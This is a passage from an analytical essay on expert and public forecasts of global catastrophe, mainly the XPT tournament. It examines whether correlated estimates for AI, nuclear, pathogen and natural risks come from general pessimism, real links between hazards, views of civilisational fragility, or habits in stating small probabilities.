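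Even a published correlation between people's AI estimates and their totals would be weak evidence of general pessimism, because the total includes AI. Subtracting each person's AI estimate from their total would be better, but random errors would still push the correlation between AI and the remainder downwards. For example, if someone carelessly enters 12% for AI instead of 10%, the remainder shrinks by two points. Respondents also disagreed about what belongs in the remainder. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right.

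The medians suggest that experts can change their view of AI without changing their view of everything else. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the AI estimate of 10% from the total of 15% leaves about five percentage points for other causes. In the slow scenario, an AI estimate of 2% that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about five points. This calculation is rough because medians don't add and subtract exactly. It also compares the same people's estimates for two imagined futures, so it doesn't show whether the experts with the highest AI estimates also have the highest estimates for nuclear war.

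*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. That leaves plenty of disagreement that a shared factor could explain, but the split does not show whether the same experts give higher forecasts on every question.

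Expert surveys often report only totals, sometimes deliberately. The University of Queensland (2026) says that its researchers removed identifying details from a study of AI risks and reported answers in aggregate, which limited the potential for individual interests to influence the results. But a correlation table would also be an aggregate and would not reveal who gave which answer.

### From the public's ratings to experts' probabilities

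Little has been published on experts, but the public's ratings might serve as a substitute. Sjöberg's work gives some support for this. He found that experts' risk judgements have a similar structure to the public's, and that experts differ mainly in the level they assign to risks in their own field. Nuclear experts rated the risk of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but they rated radon, a natural source of radiation, about the same. The XPT's AI specialists differed in the opposite direction, giving higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did. A general disposition does not easily explain how either the nuclear experts or the AI specialists judged the risk in their own field.

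The level of the public's answers is a poor guide to that of experts' answers. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters thought AI harms more likely than experts did. In LEAP's ninth wave, the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

Ratings and probabilities also measure different things. Sjöberg argues that people rating a risk respond mostly to how bad the outcome would be, and that its probability matters little once it passes a quite low threshold. Answers also depend on who is in danger. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The Finnish respondents rated dangers in their own lives, while XPT forecasters estimated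 the chance that a tenth of humanity would die.

Rating scales are also too coarse for the smallest probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' slider moved in steps of one percentage point, so a superforecaster who agreed with the XPT median of 0.38% for extinction by AI would have had to choose between 0% and 1%. On the Finnish scale, both that superforecaster and someone who thought the chance was one in a million would presumably have answered "unlikely". Although public ratings can show that people who worry about one hazard tend to worry about others, they can't show whether respondents' probability estimates differ by a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.

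## Can real links between the dangers explain the pattern?

Someone who expects powerful AI may have good reasons to raise several risk estimates at once. If AI makes deadly pathogens easier to build and nuclear deterrence less stable, a high estimate for AI should go with higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A consistent view of how the dangers connect would then explain the correlation in the XPT without any appeal to temperament.

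### How AI could add to the other dangers

AI is linked to biological risk mainly through skill. Clancy draws on a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that difficult laboratory work has been the main obstacle to biological weapons, whereas a major obstacle to nuclear terrorism has been getting the materials. An AI system can't supply enriched uranium, but it might replace some of the specialists that a biological weapons project needs. Clancy also cites a 2023 working paper by Soice and colleagues on language models as tutors for developing bioweapons. Critics objected that the paper did not compare the models with an ordinary search engine. It is also unclear how much written advice would help, since some laboratory skill is never written down. Clancy still thinks some barriers will probably fall substantially.

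AI is linked to nuclear risk through the behaviour of governments. The Institute for Security and Technology worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), which appeared while the XPT was under way. The report singles out the combination of machine learning and nuclear weapons systems as a concern because it could affect each nuclear-armed state and relations between them.

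XPT participants had both links in mind. Hadshar lists bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways they thought AI might cause a catastrophe, along with nanobots, attacks on supply chains and novel technologies. A forecaster could also connect the dangers without thinking that AI causes the others. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, further breakthroughs are likely to make more devastating weapons possible and help people use them more effectively. Someone who expects fast technological progress in general could give higher estimates for AI, biological and nuclear risks for that reason alone.

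The links should be stronger for some outcomes than for others. In Scientific American, a RAND researcher describes a team's study of how AI might cause human extinction. The team concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, but it considered extinction by pandemic plausible. If real links produce the correlations, people's estimates of AI extinction should correlate more strongly with their estimates of extinction by engineered pathogens than with their estimates of nuclear extinction. This can't be tested with the published medians, because they don't show how each person's estimates relate to one another.

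### Which question a death belonged to

As the XPT questions were worded, one disaster could count twice. The nuclear question, which appears in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, concerned deaths from "incidents involving nuclear weapons". An event counted if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons during the previous year. Deaths in a nuclear winter counted too. Deaths counted regardless of who or what started the war, so those from a nuclear exchange set off by an AI system would count as nuclear.

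The main pathogen question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would be the cause of death, so a pathogen that an AI designed and released would qualify. It is less clear whether such a pathogen would qualify under the separate questions on biological attacks by states and non-state actors because, as Williams notes, an AI might not count as a non-state actor.

A participant who thought AI would kill mainly through a pathogen could therefore correctly include the same deaths in both estimates. Another set of forecasts, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, explicitly allows this. Under its rules, an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

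Those forecasts also hint at how much overlap people have in mind. They range from 1% to 40% for AI but only from 2% to 2.5% for biological weapons. If these are the lowest and highest individual forecasts, people who differed by a factor of forty on AI nearly agreed on biological weapons. Whoever gave AI 40% must have thought that biological weapons would play a part in only a small share of AI disasters.

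The XPT medians are also weak evidence against a lot of double counting. The superforecasters' figures for a catastrophe by 2100 from nuclear weapons, AI, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 8%, less than the 9.05% they gave to all causes together. If there were a lot of double counting, the sum should be larger than the total. The evidence is weak because medians don't add up exactly and the total also covers causes missing from the list.

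### How much correlation a link can produce

A real link between two dangers does not guarantee a strong correlation between people's estimates of them. Suppose two forecasters agree that powerful AI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe directly and would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe from 3% to 5%. They disagree only about the chance that it will arrive this century, which one puts at 20% and the other at 80%.

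| | Chance of powerful AI | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 20% | 2% | 3.4% |
| Believer | 80% | 8% | 4.6% |

The believer's AI estimate is four times the doubter's, but the nuclear estimate is only about 1.35 times as high. If forecasters disagreed about nothing else, this difference would still produce a perfect rank correlation, because it would put them in the same order on both risks. But they disagree about nuclear risk for many other reasons. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT data, found that the 95th percentile of nonzero estimates for nuclear extinction was about 5,800 times the 5th. With differences that large, a factor of 1.35 would have little effect on the forecasters' order on nuclear risk.

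The link between AI and nuclear risk would produce a strong correlation only if AI were a major reason why people expect a nuclear catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' estimates for 2030, which were 0.5% for nuclear catastrophe and 0.01% for AI catastrophe. They evidently didn't think the nuclear risk depended much on advanced AI. The link with engineered pathogens could be stronger, since AI may account for a larger share of that risk.

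After the tournament, the organisers also asked participants to assume that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. Their answers can show how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about its arrival. Hadshar gives the following medians for extinction by 2100.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| AI can cheaply replace human labour, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
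| World output grows by over 15% in a year by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks by less than a fifth on a log scale under the assumption about labour, and by about half under the assumption about growth. At most 23 experts answered, and the conditional questions defined extinction less carefully than the original one. Even so, the two groups still disagree greatly when both assume that powerful AI has arrived.

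### Clancy's comparison with natural disasters

Clancy's argument from the XPT's question about non-anthropogenic catastrophes runs like this:

1. People who give high estimates for AI also give high estimates for biological and nuclear catastrophes, but real links could explain that.
2. AI has no obvious influence on asteroids or volcanoes, so real links can't explain a difference in estimates for natural disasters.
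3. There is such a difference. The third of respondents most concerned about AI gave a natural catastrophe by 2100 a 0.14% chance, while the least concerned third gave it 0.01%.
4. Both groups can't be right. Either people who are worried about AI are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general, or people who are not worried about it are too optimistic.
5. Clancy identifies the worried people with the domain experts and the unworried people with the superforecasters. He thinks the experts are more likely to be the biased group, partly because of the kind of person who becomes an expert on catastrophe.

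His choice of hazard is a good one because the question excluded natural pathogens, so views about AI's effect on medicine should not have influenced the answers. Any direct effect of AI would probably also push the estimates in opposite directions, with people who expect a lot from AI giving slightly *lower* estimates for natural catastrophes. Powerful AI might help to detect and deflect asteroids, and if it killed everyone in 2060, a volcano could not cause human extinction in 2090.

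Some of the dangers are linked indirectly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a scenario in which people mistake the explosion from an asteroid or comet for a nuclear attack and start a nuclear war. A forecaster who thinks that AI will make nuclear forces quicker to react might therefore raise their asteroid estimate a little. But a fourteenfold difference would require a long chain of unlikely events.

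The last part of the argument is weaker, because a third of respondents sorted by concern about AI is not the same as a group of experts or superforecasters. The superforecasters' median for a natural catastrophe was 0.05%, only about a third of the most concerned respondents' figure. It was also five times the 0.01% from the least concerned third, so it would be odd to use that 0.01% as the superforecasters' view.

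The group sizes do not match either. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* counts 163 forecasts of AI extinction, so a third is about 54 people, but 88 superforecasters answered that question. So at least 34 superforecasters must be outside the least concerned third. Clancy's comparison therefore does not show how far superforecasters and experts differ on natural disasters.

### A belief that civilisation is fragile

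There is also a gap between finding that people are wrong about volcanoes and concluding that they are pessimistic about everything. Each catastrophe estimate combines two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(mass death given the event)

The chance of a supereruption depends on geology, but the chance that it kills 800 million people if one occurs depends on food stocks, trade, governments and how people behave when harvests fail. Someone who thinks modern civilisation copes badly with large shocks will think mass deaths more likely after almost any disaster, including an asteroid impact, without expecting more disasters.

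In the invented example below, two forecasters agree on how likely each event is by 2100. They disagree only about how well civilisation would cope.

| Event | Chance of event | Chance of mass death, robust view | Chance of mass death, fragile view | Catastrophe, robust view | Catastrophe, fragile view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disrupts power and supply networks worldwide | 10% | 4% | 40% | 0.4% | 4% |
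| Large nuclear war | 8% | 10% | 60% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Supereruption or large impact | 0.2% | 5% | 70% | 0.01% | 0.14% |

The last row reproduces Clancy's two figures exactly. The forecaster with the fragile view expects no more wars, AI failures or eruptions than the other forecaster, but gives higher estimates for all three catastrophes and so would look like a general pessimist in any table of correlations.

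Some of the hazards could cause mass death in the same way. Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war and particles from a supereruption could both block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a person's beliefs about how people would then feed themselves should affect both their nuclear and volcanic estimates. Solar storms are an even clearer case. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, space weather posed almost no risk for most of human history but poses a significant one now. The risk has grown because of what people have come to depend on, not because the Sun has become more dangerous.

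Participants' written arguments also addressed severity. Hadshar reports that sceptics about AI extinction mentioned the difficult logistics, the millions of people in remote places and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves. Remote populations matter much more for extinction than for the death of a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster could think that civilisation is fragile but that humans would be hard to wipe out.

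The medians give mixed support to the idea that the groups differ over how fragile humanity is. For engineered pathogens, the experts' extinction median is about 33% of their catastrophe median, compared with 1.25% for the superforecasters. For AI, the figures are close, at 25% and 18%. If the experts simply thought humanity was more fragile, the gap should be clear in both cases. However, different experts answered about AI and pathogens, and an AI that wanted to kill people might not stop at a tenth of them, even if civilisation were robust.

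Pessimism could also lead people to believe in fragility. A pessimistic person may find it easy to imagine famine and collapse, and so may give a high severity estimate. Splitting the estimate in two shows where people disagree but doesn't explain why they disagree.

### What the geological record allows

Unlike AI catastrophes, volcanic eruptions have left a long record, so it is possible to check both of Clancy's figures against nature. A 2021 version of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* puts the average interval between supereruptions at about 50,000 years. The XPT questions covered roughly 78 years, so the chance of at least one by 2100 is

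1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^78 ≈ 0.16%.

Large impacts are much rarer. The same article puts the chance that an impact will cause human extinction before 2100 at one in a million, or 0.0001%. The fossil record suggests a chance of similar size for the very worst natural events. *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* lists three great mass extinctions in the past 444 million years, and a possible fourth. Four in that time would put the chance of another over 78 years at less than one in a million.

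Asteroid impacts that could kill a tenth of humanity would be more common than those that could kill everyone, but volcanoes still seem much more likely to cause a disaster of that size. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* gives model-based estimates of 1% for volcanoes, 0.2% for solar storms and 0.02% for asteroids. These estimates must refer to much smaller disasters than the XPT's, since the same list gives 22% for a natural pandemic, but the volcanic estimate is still fifty times the one for asteroids.

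The table below therefore uses supereruptions alone. It multiplies the chance of an eruption by a range of possible severities. The right-hand column shows the results if supereruptions came every 20,000 years instead, to test how much the results depend on the rate.

| Chance that a supereruption kills a tenth of humanity | Catastrophe by 2100, one eruption per 50,000 years | Catastrophe by 2100, one eruption per 20,000 years |
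|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 0.008% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.016% | 0.04% |
| 25% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.14% | 0.35% |

If supereruptions happen once every 50,000 years, the least concerned third's answer of 0.01% implies that a supereruption would have about a 6% chance of killing 800 million people. The most concerned third's answer of 0.14% implies a chance of about 90%, and the superforecasters' median of 0.05% implies 32%.

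In ratio terms, the lower answer is closer to the calculated risk if the severity is below about 24%, and the higher answer is closer if it is above that. At 24%, the unconcerned third's answer would be too low by a factor of 3.7, and the concerned third's would be too high by the same factor. With the faster rate, the threshold falls to just under 10%.

We can't tell from history whether a supereruption would kill a tenth of humanity. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) takes *Homo sapiens* to be at least 200,000 years old, so at one eruption per 50,000 years our ancestors lived through about four supereruptions. The species survived, but nobody knows whether any of the eruptions killed a tenth of the people alive. One of them, Toba, may have come close to wiping out our ancestors, but that claim is contentious. The effects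 could also be different today, because modern people have grain stores and global trade but also cities that depend on both.

On the slower rate, 0.01% looks somewhat better than 0.14%, because 90% is a very confident judgement about an event that no modern society has experienced. But the most concerned third could have counted other events besides supereruptions. Smaller, more frequent eruptions could also kill a tenth of humanity if civilisation is fragile enough, and solar storms could add to the risk. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* gives a model-based range for solar storms of 0.00066% to 0.71%, so people could reasonably disagree by a wide margin.

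### Estimates that fragility can't explain

Fragility, the chance of mass death given an event, can't exceed 100%, so an estimate for a natural catastrophe shouldn't be higher than the chance of the events that might cause it. This limit matters little for the typical answer in either third, but it rules out some of the extreme individual answers on extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use humanity's survival so far to put an upper limit on natural extinction risk. If the risk had been one in 87,000 every year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about 10%. At one in 14,000 a year, it would have been less than one in a million. They conclude that the annual risk is likely below one in 87,000 and almost certainly below one in 14,000. Over 78 years, these limits come to about 0.09% and 0.56%.

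The superforecasters' median for natural extinction by 2100, 0.0043%, is well below both limits. But *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that the 95th percentile of the non-zero answers was 0.0129% a year, or about 1% by 2100. The highest answer works out at 50%.

One fair objection to the limit is that prehistoric survival is a poor guide to the present, because hunter-gatherers did not rely on power grids or imported food. But an estimate of 1% would still be too high, even if every supereruption caused extinction. The chance of a supereruption by 2100 is about 0.16%, or 0.4% at the faster rate, and an impact of the necessary size is far less likely. A solar storm could ruin electrical grids, but it is hard to see how it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

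Some of the low answers are just as hard to defend. Nine participants, six of them superforecasters, gave natural extinction a chance of exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was equivalent to about one in 6.6 million by 2100, although the published estimate for an extinction-level impact alone is one in a million. These forecasters can't defend their answers by arguing that civilisation is robust, because an extinction-level impact is by definition one that humanity does not survive. Some of the extreme answers in both directions may reflect difficulty with very small numbers rather than beliefs about natural risks.

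### How to tell fragility from pessimism

The simplest test would be to ask participants first for the chance of a supereruption by 2100, and then for the chance that one would kill a tenth of humanity. If beliefs about fragility explain Clancy's result, people worried about AI should give about the same chance of an eruption as everyone else, but a higher chance that it would kill that many people. If they have a general tendency to expect bad events, they should also give a higher chance of an eruption.

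Researchers could also tell everyone the eruption rate before asking for estimates. Disagreement about how often volcanoes erupt should then mostly disappear, but disagreement about severity would remain. They could then give people detailed evidence about food stocks and crops that grow with less sunlight. Forecasters whose estimates depend on a view of the food supply should revise their volcanic and nuclear estimates together, but not their estimates for disasters that don't threaten harvests. A general pessimist would have less reason to revise only the volcanic and nuclear estimates.

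Even without new questions, the pattern of correlations across hazards could help distinguish fragility from general pessimism. If fragility is the explanation, estimates for nuclear war and supereruptions should correlate especially strongly, because both hazards can cause famine by blocking sunlight. These estimates should correlate less with those for an AI that deliberately hunts people down, since having enough food would offer little protection against it. General pessimism should raise all three estimates, regardless of how each hazard would kill people.

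## How much comes from the way people put small chances into numbers?

Two people can agree that every catastrophe is "very unlikely" and still look like a pessimist and an optimist if one writes 1% for each and the other writes 0.001%. The first person's estimates will all be a thousand times higher, although they disagree only about which number means "very unlikely".

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recounted a podcast appearance by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction. When the podcast's host asked whether that meant zero, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was maybe 15%. Even the XPT's AI specialists gave a median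 of only 3%.

The way people put chances into numbers matters more for tiny probabilities than for most quantities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal compares estimating tiny probabilities with estimating the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked up the population still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than about a billion, so their guess can be off by at most about five orders of magnitude. A small probability has no such lower limit, and one in ten thousand and one in ten billion can both feel like "almost never".

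titotal also describes a habit under the name "humility bias". An imaginary friend, Ed, has to estimate the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If Ed follows the same rule for every hazard he knows little about, all his estimates will be high, even if he isn't gloomy about any of them.

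### Opposite opinions, similar numbers

In the invented example below, each of six forecasters thinks one of two dangers is "very unlikely" and the other "extremely unlikely". Farid and Greta turn these words into ordinary percentages, Hugo and Ines into smaller decimals, and Jonas and Katya into long odds.

| Forecaster | AI, in words | Supervolcano, in words | AI | Supervolcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
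| Farid | very unlikely | extremely unlikely | 5% | 1% |
| Greta | extremely unlikely | very unlikely | 1% | 5% |
| Hugo | very unlikely | extremely unlikely | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Ines | extremely unlikely | very unlikely | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Jonas | very unlikely | extremely unlikely | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Katya | extremely unlikely | very unlikely | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

When people describe their worry in words, those more worried about AI are exactly those less worried about supervolcanoes, so the correlation is −1. But the rank correlation between their numerical estimates is 0.83, and the correlation between the logarithms of those estimates is 0.85. These strong positive correlations come from people's habits in putting small chances into numbers, even though their opinions about the two risks are opposite.

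### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The best evidence that the numbers people give only loosely reflect their beliefs comes from a public survey run alongside the XPT. The respondents were 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to Williams. They first gave percentages, and the medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

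| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimates for extinction from any cause and extinction from AI both fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The any-cause median was 2.5 times the AI median in the first survey and twice the AI median in the second. The new method acted almost like a single multiplier on both answers, and a habit in how people put small chances into numbers would have to act the same way to produce a shared factor.

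The lower answers may not be more accurate. The respondents' median for extinction from all causes was 15 times lower than the published one-in-a-million estimate for an asteroid or comet impact alone. titotal concludes that one or both sets of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear what caused the drop. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader thought that odds alone would lower the answers, since people mostly see odds for things like lotteries, while everyday percentages usually lie between 5% and 95%. Another suspected the examples and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die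 landing on five (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the format would be.

The institute's researchers have tested part of this by removing the rarest examples from the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then chose the lowest probability on offer. He said they might be badly calibrated, or they might only mean that the risk is very low. If they only mean that, the exact number doesn't measure how likely they think the risk is, and correlations between such answers partly reflect how people choose to express "very low".

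The experiment still doesn't show that number habits caused the correlations in the XPT. Habits affect correlations only when they differ between people answering the same question in the same format, because lowering everyone's estimates by the same factor leaves correlations unchanged. The experiment makes large differences of this kind plausible, but it didn't measure them.

### Are experts affected too?

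One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the XPT participants to be less sensitive to the format than the public, because most of the experts had already formed considered views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but said the effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the commenter argued, both groups would be less sensitive than the public, but the published medians would still be nearly meaningless.

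AI researchers' answers to questions about AI do depend on the format of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them, run in the autumn of 2023 by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. The survey asked half of them for the probability that AI would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and the other half for the year in which that probability would reach certain levels. The first half's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second half's put it 17 years away. This effect is much smaller than the one among the public, though it concerns dates and middling probabilities, where there is less room for error.

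The same researchers' answers about extinction look rough as well. Separate groups gave these medians:

| Probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

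Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question left the median at exactly 5%. Many respondents probably chose from a short list of round numbers.

Grace and colleagues think an effect like the one in the public survey might apply to AI researchers to some extent, although the researchers' expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so seeing more examples of risks seems unlikely to lower their answers drastically. This is weak reassurance, because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it, and thinking about AI doesn't give them practice in telling one in a thousand from one in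 a million.

Experts can also take their numbers from other experts. titotal imagines a prominent thinker giving a new risk a 5% chance, and colleagues deferring to that figure until it becomes the moderate position. The XPT's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. But an anchor that pulls everyone towards the same number reduces the differences between their estimates. Anchoring could contribute to a shared factor only if some participants were generally more swayed by anchors than others.

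Nobody had repeated the odds experiment with experts or superforecasters when Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in September 2024. The institute had already started a large experiment on low and medium probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up.

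These experiments use questions with known answers, such as a person's chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, one in 300,000, and she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. The example raised her estimate and made it more accurate, so examples of rare events don't always push people towards the smallest number they can think of.

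### Spread and round numbers in the XPT

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) used the tournament's raw data to measure how widely the forecasts varied. The table converts his annual risks into risks by 2100. The percentiles leave out answers of exactly zero, and "natural causes" excludes pathogens.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Orders of magnitude between 5th and 95th | Exact zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
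|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 4.7 | 5 of 157 | 5 |
| AI | 0.00009% | 1% | 37% | 5.6 | 7 of 163 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 3.8 | 10 of 161 | 8 |
| Natural causes | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | 4.8 | 9 of 159 | 6 |

The medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes are all round numbers, although each comes from about 150 people. The smallest answers above zero, one in 100 billion for AI and one in a trillion for nuclear war, are also round. The people who gave them probably chose how many zeros to write rather than calculating a probability. A commenter beneath the institute's announcement also thought rounding could explain why the confidence intervals around the medians are so narrow when opinions vary so much. If many people choose 1%, the median will stay at 1% in most samples, whatever everyone else answers.

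Between 3% and 6% of the answers to each question were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros in the table. Grilo calls these answers unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but he supposes the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk.

Building a track record gives superforecasters little practice at telling very small probabilities apart. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores only 0.000001 worse than a forecast of zero. Good scores on short-range questions are therefore almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

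People's habits with numbers can't account for all of the spread, however. If people differed only in a personal multiplier that they applied to every risk, someone whose AI estimate was a tenth of the typical one would also have a nuclear estimate a tenth of the typical one, and both sets of estimates would span the same number of orders of magnitude. The AI estimates span almost two more. The median for AI is ten times the median for nuclear war, but at the 5th percentile the nuclear estimate is about seven times the AI one. Participants must also have disagreed about AI in a way that such a multiplier doesn't capture.

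### What rounding and zeros do to a correlation

The invented forecasters from earlier show how differently zeros and rounding affect the three kinds of correlation. In the first case, Jonas enters zero for supervolcanoes and Katya enters zero for AI, to save typing 0.0001%. An analyst working with logarithms must then either drop both people or replace their zeros with a small number, such as one in a quadrillion. In the second case, everyone's original answers are rounded to whole percentages.

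| Treatment of the answers | Ordinary correlation | Logarithmic correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Two zeros, with both people dropped from the logarithmic analysis | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Two zeros, replaced by one in a quadrillion | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Rounded to whole percentages | 0.20 | only two people left | 0.92 |

None of this affects the ordinary correlation much, because Farid's and Greta's answers almost entirely determine it. In Grilo's data on natural causes, one person's answer of 50% makes up about 70% of the sum of everyone's annual risks, so an ordinary correlation with those estimates would mostly describe a single forecaster.

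The correlation between the logarithms of people's estimates reflects differences among small numbers, but it depends heavily on how the analyst handles zeros. Replacing each zero with a small positive number gives great weight to a value the analyst made up.

Rank correlation is least affected by the zeros, since Jonas's and Katya's answers were already the lowest in their columns and keep their places. But rounding can still change it. In the last row, Hugo, Ines, Jonas and Katya all have 0% for both dangers, so they tie for last place on both lists. This hides their opposite opinions and raises the correlation to 0.92. (Tied people share the average of the places they occupy, and the simple formula for rank correlation no longer applies.) In the XPT, only a few per cent of participants tied at zero, so the effect of the zeros should be much smaller. Ties at popular round numbers could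 have a larger effect.

None of these methods removes the effect of people's habits in choosing numbers. If a person writes 1% for every unlikely event, their estimates for unlikely disasters will all rank high compared with other people's, however an analyst computes the correlation.

### Unlikely good outcomes

Estimates for unlikely good events can help distinguish pessimism from habits in how people put small chances into numbers. A generally pessimistic person should give high numbers to disasters and average or low numbers to, say, a decade without a war anywhere in the world. Someone who turns "very unlikely" into 5% should give high numbers to both. So number habits are the better explanation if forecasters with high estimates for disasters also tend to have high estimates for unlikely good outcomes, and pessimism is the better explanation if they tend to have low ones.

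The 2023 AI Impacts survey came close to this test. It asked respondents to assume that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans will exist one day, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, and that 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

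Optimists were also less likely to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and 48.4% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. This implies about 78% among those who were not optimists. Part of the difference is automatic, because people who give extremely bad outcomes a high probability are less likely to count as optimists.

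Answers must add up to 100%, which limits what the survey can show about people's number habits. Someone who gives extremely bad outcomes 60% has at most 40% left for extremely good ones. If people divide 100% among five outcomes and their answers for each vary equally widely, the average correlation between two outcomes must be −0.25, regardless of what they believe. The rule also stops people from inflating every answer at once. Ed could give 5% to each of a hundred unlikely events if asked about each separately, but not in a single question where only one of them can happen.

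Under this rule, both extremes can rise together only if the outcomes in between fall. A respondent who gives high numbers to both extremes is therefore saying that AI will probably change the world drastically, for better or worse. That is an opinion about AI and may not reflect how the respondent puts small chances into numbers. The survey is good evidence that not everyone with a high estimate of disaster is generally pessimistic, but it is much weaker evidence about how people handle small probabilities.

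A better test would use separate questions about good outcomes that don't depend on AI, so that a belief in rapid technological change couldn't raise both the good and bad estimates. It could also include events with known probabilities. If a forecaster put a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning at 1%, the estimate would be 3,000 times too high, and an analyst could correct the forecaster's catastrophe estimates for their average error on such questions. The known events should include pleasant ones, like winning a lottery, because a real pessimist might also overestimate deaths from lightning.

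A reader of *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, one of the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for further work, similarly suggested that the institute recompute the XPT forecasts without the people who handle small probabilities badly, or give more weight to those who handle them well. Recomputing the correlations in the same way would show how much of the link between AI and asteroid estimates remains among people who understand probabilities as small as one in a million.

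## Is it temperament, or a different picture of how the world changes?

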